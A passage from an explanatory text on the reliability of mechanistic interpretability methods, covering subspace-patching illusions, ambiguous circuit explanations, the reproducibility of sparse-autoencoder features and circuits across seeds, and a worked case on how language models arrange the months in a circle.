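The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues tested all the directions on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting does not explain the difference.

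After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' gene models, directions fitted for their effect sometimes transferred more of the output difference than swapping the layer's entire state did, but this also happened in untrained networks.

The problem also affects attempts to edit facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also show that a popular fact-editing method can work in much the same way, which would explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

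### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these patches reveal facts about how networks represent information and are not illusory. A layer's activations naturally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part.

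They support this by applying the test to h₃ in the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

However, this calculation uses the shortened direction as it is, while patching normally uses a direction of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 restores the full effect, because the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does this rescaling, although they expect it to make the result worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction matters in a network with one output. The copying network therefore cannot show whether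 the test works in a model like GPT-2.

Their objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also criticise measuring the model's preference by the logarithm of the odds. If the model's probability for the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, that would count as a reduction of about 50%, although its answer would be the same.

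Makelov and colleagues chose this measure because several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction on this measure would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. The effect is real, but it is much weaker evidence than a patch that changes most answers.

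Wu and colleagues point out that each fact direction was trained on a single pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Training only had to find a direction that produced the second prompt's answer, and that direction would probably not work for other landmarks. This weakens any claim that the directions store facts, as Makelov and colleagues also concluded.

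The two groups agree on most of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. An analyst who finds a direction by its effect should therefore report how many answers it changes on new examples, patch the whole component for comparison, and check how much of the effect depends on activation values that cannot influence later layers.

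### Alignments that fit random networks

DAS usually looks for directions, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight lines. Interchange interventions don't require this assumption. An analyst could transform the activations with any reversible function, swap some of the transformed values, and reverse the transformation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer has different activations for every input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

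The result is less surprising given how much the function can do. If the activations differ for every input, the function can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and store that value where the swap happens. After the swap, it can output activations that make the remaining layers produce the predicted answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the function did the computation.

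Such a function might exist but be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They first used the task with two pairs. With straight directions, they could match the algorithm that computes L and R to the network's early layers, but the match was much worse in the third layer. With a flexible function, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so any conclusion about where the network stores L and R depended on the choice of function. The most flexible function also achieved an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

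They then tested the two-name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses one. A flexible function reached an IIA of 100% on new examples in randomly weighted models of every size. It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less closely.

In practice, flexible functions did not match every algorithm. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first item before working out the answer, and its IIA stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues suspect their function was still not flexible enough.

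Straight directions were more informative. In the 410-million-weight model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. A high IIA with a simple function is therefore some evidence about the network, provided that the network stores the variable in a simple way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Probes raise the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one response to it. An analyst can at least fit the same kind of function to an untrained copy of the network and report both results.

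### Two pathways that are each enough

Even with simple methods, two explanations can pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network that has only two internal units. The input X is 0 or 1, both units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A OR B

The usual way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. Here, ablating a unit means setting it to 0.

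| Circuit | Units set to 0 | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | B | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | A | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | none | 0 | 1 |
| Neither unit | A and B | 0 | 0 |

The full network outputs 0 for X = 0 and 1 for X = 1, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly. One analyst could report that A produces the output, and another that B does.

If we prefer the smallest circuit, we rule out {A, B} but still have a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie. The smallest circuits are also wrong here, because the network uses both units.

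An analyst can settle the question by changing one unit in the full network, leaving the other alone, and comparing the result with what each circuit implies. Circuit {A} holds B at 0, so it implies that changing B will make no difference, and circuit {B} implies the same about A.

| Input and change | Full network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
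| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. The first two rows are interchange interventions, because the unit would have had the value 1 if the input had been 1.

The last two rows show why ablating one unit at a time can mislead. When X is 1, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Language models behave like this too, because other parts can compensate when one is missing.

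Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer. The analyst can identify which circuit this network uses by setting each unit separately, but not by running the ablation test, however many inputs they try. Adding tests never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

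### Every explanation of a small network

The two-pathway network was built by hand to be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training produces the same ambiguity, using trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

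More than one algorithm can compute XOR. For inputs P and Q, one is "P or Q, but not both", and another is "P without Q, or Q without P". The two have different intermediate steps, so a researcher might hope to find out which one the network uses.

In the first of two searches, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each unit in these circuits a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

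In their second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The first total probably overstates the number of distinct explanations. In the two-pathway network, for example, {A} and {A, B} would count separately although one contains the other. The second search is harder to dismiss because two different algorithms passed a demanding test in the same network.

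The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match from the second search.

Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how ambiguous its circuits are.

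### Testing published circuits

Researchers can still test whether a particular circuit has the properties they claim for it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) did this for six circuits from earlier work. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, so the right circuit was known. The other four came from trained transformers.

One study ablated the links outside a circuit by replacing their values with values from a similar prompt. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which should continue with a number above 73, the replacement values came from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. This keeps the meaning of the sentence but removes the information the task depends on.

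There were three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if its share is clearly outside 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after ablating the circuit, the remaining network's performance should have no relation to the full model's. If it does, some of the relevant information is still there.
- **Minimality:** removing any link should matter more than removing a useless one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed links from those. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of links they tested.

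| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing between two names | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs passed every test, so a correct circuit can pass them. On the first two tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a problem, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A flawed circuit could pass if too few prompts are used, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

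The circuits that failed were still far better than random ones. Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random circuits and tested whether it reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of them. The circuits for names and years passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's links. These circuits therefore contain parts that matter, but they are not exact accounts of the mechanism. About half of the links in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model.

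Measuring only the damage from ablating a circuit was a less reliable test. For names and years, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This disappeared when Shi and colleagues ablated with zeros instead of values from a similar prompt, so the ablation method caused it.

### Is there one right explanation?

Researchers disagree about what follows if several explanations pass every available test. Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network can handle new data only because it has absorbed some of the structure of its training data, and that its internal steps are therefore an explanation researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and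 Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer; giving the same outputs is not enough.

The two-pathway network supports this view. The network uses both units, so {A} is wrong even when an ablation test cannot detect the mistake. Researchers can also read every weight and repeat every experiment exactly, which few other scientists can do.

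*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Matching intermediate steps also requires a way to translate activations into steps, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted translation will match almost any algorithm. A realist can answer that a fact may exist before anyone knows how to establish it. That is a good reason to keep looking for the true algorithm, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two algorithms that both have an IIA of 100%.

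Pragmatists consider an explanation good if it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. On this view, the 159 perfect matches for XOR are a problem only if choosing the wrong one would lead someone to do the wrong thing.

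Sometimes it would. An engineer who believes in circuit {A} can predict the network's normal output perfectly, but if the engineer disables A, B will keep the behaviour going. A pragmatist can add "switching the behaviour off" to the list of uses, and {A} then fails the test. But this works only for uses that someone has thought of, and each addition brings the pragmatist's test closer to the realist's. A test of usefulness also needs a null model, since an explanation of a random network might score well on a poorly designed benchmark.

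Others choose between explanations by simplicity and further virtues, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed such criteria for interpretability in a companion paper. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues partly support this approach, because simple functions, unlike flexible ones, distinguished trained networks from random ones.

But {A} and {B} were equally simple, and both were simpler than the correct answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. Searching only for straight directions also assumes that networks store information that way, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored differently.

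*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a mostly pragmatic position. Researchers may choose which behaviour to explain, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure errors, but the network then determines which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Researchers who have run only an ablation test on the two-pathway network should report that either pathway is enough to produce the output, not that the network uses A.

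## Repeating the finding with new seeds, data and models

An automatic search for circuits in the two-pathway network might return {A} or {B}, depending on the order in which it tries the units. Rerunning the search in a different order would reveal this.

Researchers can repeat a finding in three ways, and each makes a different kind of accident unlikely.

| What they repeat | What stays the same | What agreement makes unlikely |
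|---|---|---|
| The analysis, with a new seed or new prompts | The network | A lucky draw in the analysis |
| The training, with a new seed | The network's design, the data and the method | An accident of one training run |
| The study, on another model or dataset | Usually the method | A peculiarity of one model or dataset |

Showing that training regularly produces a pattern requires analyzing multiple trained networks, not just repeating the analysis on one. Nguyen trained many networks, so he could report that a mechanism for multiplication appears in about 80% of training runs.

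### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations number their latents differently, so researchers have to pair the latents up before they can count how many the SAEs share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two small dictionaries have these similarities:

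| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second option.

Each latent has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold rules out chance matches. In the 768-dimensional space of their main example, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

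### How far the dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

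A latent without a match can still have a convincing description. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its similarity to the closest latent in the other SAE was about 0.1. A latent like this reflects something in the activations, but an analyst cannot assume that another SAE would contain it.

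The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Same partner in encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar in both |
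|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. They scored 0.007 lower on average, on a scale where 0 is as bad as deleting the activations and 1 is perfect. Similar scores therefore do not show that two SAEs have learned the same features.

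The share of matching latents also depends heavily on the threshold, so a report that two dictionaries "share half their features" means little unless it states the threshold used. For the same type of SAE on Qwen3-8B, trained on 50 million tokens, 73% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

These figures may even be too high for independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement could come from those shared weights.

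Even within a single SAE, a latent that is active on a text can also fail to activate when the text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by rewording texts without changing their meaning. When they let GPT-2 SAEs use 128 latents at a time instead of 32, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rarely used latent stayed active after the rewording fell from 65% to 50%. Some of those latents may respond to wording rather than meaning, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

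### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose one dictionary has three latents that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another dictionary has these three:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

The first dictionary builds the activation (1, 4, 1) from its latents in the amounts 1, 4 and 1, and the second uses the amounts 3, 3 and 0. Both reconstructions are exact, and either dictionary can build any other point in the space if the amounts may be negative. But no latent in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7.

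Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the other 95. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

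Deleting the unstable latents hurt reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

As a group, however, the unstable latents from one SAE occupied much the same part of the space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. They also found the plane, but divided it differently from run to run. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so agreement on where they lie is much less specific than agreement on a plane.

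If a latent does not reappear in another SAE, an analyst can check whether that SAE covers the same region with different latents. If it does, a claim about the region may still hold, even though a claim about that particular latent does not.

Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than accurate descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but many latents still had accurate descriptions.

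### Agreement built into the method

Repeated runs are informative only if they could have disagreed. Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, build each direction by averaging representative data points, and their developers reported that these SAEs were much more stable than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the dictionaries from different runs agreed perfectly before training began, because the developers had initialized them with a clustering algorithm that returned the same clusters each time.

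Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal and ordinary SAEs from different random starts and tracked the distance between dictionaries of the same type, where 0 means identical. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones, so the archetypal constraint did not help the runs converge, at least in the Pythia model they used.

The similarity measure can also make unrelated directions appear to agree. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If every activation has an offset of (10, 10), they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their similarity rises to 0.995. In Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that the average similarity between different cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation first.

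A shared seed can have a similar effect across layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They suspect this is why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers so well.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Methods for finding circuits have the same problem. Patching every link in a network separately is slow, so researchers often use an approximation called EAP-IG. It estimates each link's effect from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an internal value changes. It then averages these estimates over the prompts and keeps the links with the highest averages.

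In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were choosing between two names, choosing a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two circuits share divided by the number of distinct links in the two combined. Two circuits of 20 links that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

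| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit and model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The resampling test draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, a procedure known as the bootstrap. A sample the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the different prompts, so the test shows how much a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher happened to have. The table's last row is not fully comparable with the others because it leaves out the verb task.

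Changing the analysis settings could make a larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 links for the year task, with three links in common, an overlap of 0.09. Each circuit matched the full model's answers about 80% of the time. For the name task, the circuits from one pair of methods had an overlap of 0.07, but each gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither described the model well.

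Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, though they describe this figure as tentative. They also distinguish instability due to sampling, which more prompts may reduce, from the lack of a unique answer, which more prompts cannot fix.

Circuits with low overlap can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied the rarity of the tokens to test whether a model copies rare and common tokens differently. The circuits contained different links, and those for rare tokens were larger, so an analyst who compared only the diagrams would have concluded that the model copies the two kinds of token differently.

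Links found only with rare tokens also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the links shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same rarity returned different circuits that did the same job.

A test that finds no difference is useful only if it could have found one. To check their test, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different parts for each rule. The test detected the difference in these six models. It could still miss differences inside a single component, because it tracked only the links between components.

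### Fine-tuning compared with its own reruns

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and attribute the difference to the kind of training. Some of that difference may be specific to one run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured such differences against the variation between runs.

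Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning used 900 worked examples, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. For each version of the model, they paired SAE latents in layer 14 with latents in layer 22 that tended to be active at the same time, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two versions is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their sets of pairs.

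The supervised models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, but two supervised runs with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Over half of the apparent effect of training was therefore no larger than the difference between two runs. The rest was still large compared with the variation among reruns. For supervised fine-tuning, the original's similarity to a rerun was 17.8 standard deviations below the reruns' similarity to each other (z = −17.8).

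Chen and colleagues also replaced the SAE with random directions. For this comparison, they measured both kinds of training against the spread of the reinforcement-learning runs.

| Change from the original model | z with trained dictionary | z with random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −15.9 | −16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 0.0 |

A random dictionary was enough to detect the change, although naming the latents involved would require a trained one. The result comes from only one random dictionary, so it might vary with others.

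None of the five models trained with reinforcement learning that could be re-examined was further from the original than the runs were from each other. Training had still raised accuracy on 100 new tasks by 36 percentage points, so the null result means only that this measurement, made on general text, could not distinguish the change from run-to-run noise.

It could even have missed a change that every run shared. Suppose each run replaces 200 of the 10,000 pairs, 100 of them the same in every run and 100 chosen at random. Each run then differs from the original by 200 pairs. Any two runs also differ from each other by 200 pairs, because each has its own 100 random replacements. Since the distances are equal, comparing them would not reveal the 100 replacements that the runs share.

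A large z-score does not make up for a small number of runs. As in a Monte Carlo test, k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1). With four reruns the limit is 0.2, even if the z-score is −17.8. Chen and colleagues later did 20 supervised runs. All of them were further from the original than from each other, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or about 0.048. They also found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

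Rebuilding the same model's pairs on another type of graphics processor also moved them, about as far as changing the seed did. An earlier version of the study reported that a third training method, DPO, had a clearer effect the longer it ran. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt everything on one type of processor, the trend disappeared and they withdrew the claim.

All these runs began from the same pretrained model, so they measure how much fine-tuning varies. Measuring how much pretraining varies would require repeating the pretraining from scratch, which takes far more compute.

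### When different models agree

Agreement between separately trained models is stronger evidence than agreement between two analyses of one model, but the models may have more in common than it seems. The five Pythia models in Makou and colleagues' study differ in size but were all trained on the same text. Their agreement suggests that the result does not depend on size within that range, but it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for models trained on other text.

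Even models from different companies learn from similar text, so several models may arrange certain words in the same way because people regularly use those words together. Two models of gene activity may likewise agree because the same genes tend to be active together in the cells each model learned from.

Models may use a pattern that comes from the text, so finding it in two models does not show whether they use it or merely inherit it. Suppose two models have a 90% chance of sharing a pattern if they use it, and also a 90% chance if they merely inherit it from the text. The Bayes factor is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so finding the pattern in both models is no evidence about whether they use it. Changing the pattern in each model and finding the same effect on the output would be evidence that they do.

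## A worked case: the circle of months in language models

GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B come from four different companies, and all of them arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. A model could use such a circle to calculate dates. To find the month six months after August, it could start at August and go halfway round, much as small transformers trained on clock arithmetic use circles to add. But these models learned from text in which nearby months often appear together, so the circle might only reflect that pattern.

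### How the circle was found

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They expected an SAE to spread such a feature over several latents with similar directions, so they sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In the plot for one cluster, the months appeared in order around a circle. Other clusters showed the same pattern for the days of the week and the years of the twentieth century, and an SAE for Mistral 7B also gave circles for days and months.

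Engels and colleagues searched 4,000 plots, four for each of 1,000 clusters, and first picked out the circles by eye. When they later scored every cluster on how poorly it split into simpler features, the months ranked 28th by one method and 105th by another. A rough ring of points somewhere in 4,000 plots would mean little, but the calendar order is much less likely to arise by chance. Twelve points can be arranged around a circle in 11!, or about 40 million, orders, and only two of them match the calendar, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Even after 4,000 attempts, the chance of a match is about 1 in 5,000. For the seven weekdays, the chance in a single plot is 1 in 360, so their order alone is much weaker evidence.

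Anyone can check the order of the months against a calendar, so the pattern's name doesn't need confirmation from a blind reader. PCA is a more serious worry because it produces smooth curves even from a random walk. However, the two ends of a random walk are far apart, so its first two components form an open arch. The months form a closed loop, which requires December's activations to be similar to January's. The circle is therefore present in the activations, in the sense that months close together in the cycle of the year have similar activations.

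### Why text about months produces a circle

We can predict that an untrained network would not show the circle. Before training, each month's token has its own unrelated list of random numbers. In a prompt like "The month of the year is April", only the last token changes from month to month, so an untrained network has nothing that could put the months in order, and training must have produced the circle.

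Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They counted how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, and adjusted for how common each word is. The resulting association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April are about as strongly associated as October and November.

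Let c₀ be a month's association with itself, c₁ the association between neighbouring months, and so on up to c₆ for months half a year apart. The associations form a 12-by-12 matrix, of which these are four rows:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ | c₂ | c₁ |
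| Feb | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ | c₂ |
| Mar | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ |
| Dec | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ |

Each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix.

Word-embedding models, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix for the whole vocabulary. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its shape when we multiply it by the matrix. To see that a cosine wave does this, number the months j = 1 to 12 and give month j the value cos(ωj). The matrix gives the same weight to the month d places later and the month d places earlier, and

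cos(ω(j + d)) + cos(ω(j − d)) = 2cos(ωd) × cos(ωj)

Each such pair therefore returns the original wave times a constant. Adding up all the months multiplies the wave by

λ = c₀ + 2c₁cos(ω) + 2c₂cos(2ω) + … + 2c₅cos(5ω) + c₆cos(6ω)

A sine wave also works, with the same λ. Both waves must repeat every twelve months, so ω = 2πk/12, where k is the number of cycles per year.

The leading eigenvectors are those with the largest λ. Suppose the association halves with each extra month of separation, from c₀ = 1 to c₆ = 1/64. The flat wave with k = 0 drops out because PCA subtracts the average. The waves with one cycle per year have λ = 1.98, those with two cycles have 0.98, and those with three have 0.61. The first two components are therefore a yearly cosine and sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. In this example the circle accounts for about 44% of the variance. The faster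 waves bend it out of its plane, which is why three-dimensional plots of the months look like a saddle.

In Wikipedia, the association between months also falls roughly exponentially with distance, and the predicted shape closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B. "May" was an exception in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they fitted the components. Leaving out a point that does not fit can make a pattern look stronger than it is. But if the verb meaning explains the exception, "May" should return to the circle when the context makes clear that it is a month, and in the language model it did.

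The circle does not require months to appear near each other in text. Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to the value for unrelated words, which imitates removing every sentence that mentions more than one month. The months still formed a circle in the right order in word embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word.

Their explanation is that much of the vocabulary is seasonal. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. All these words contribute to the same yearly wave, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects it. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

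The proofs apply only to word embeddings, so for language models the evidence is the close match. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives a similar explanation for how models arrange categories such as animal, bird and owl. A word embedding contains the circle even though it is only a table of numbers and cannot do arithmetic. Finding the circle in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model calculates with it.

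### Moving a month around the circle

GPT-2 has the circle too, but it cannot do the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked each model 144 questions of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 got 10, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing.

They then intervened on the two models that could do the task. At the token for the starting month, they fitted a probe that read the month's position on the circle from the first five principal components. They moved the activation to another month's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model had copied the month to the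 final token.

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. On a conference slide, they wrote, "Yes, the circle is causal!"

The experiment shows that these models use the circle to read which month the question names, but not how they add. Suppose we move January to April's position on the circle in "four months from January". A model that rotates around the circle moves four places from April and answers "August". A model that turns April into 4, adds 4 and converts 8 back into a month also answers "August". Both explanations predict the same result for every such swap, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

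### Six months after August

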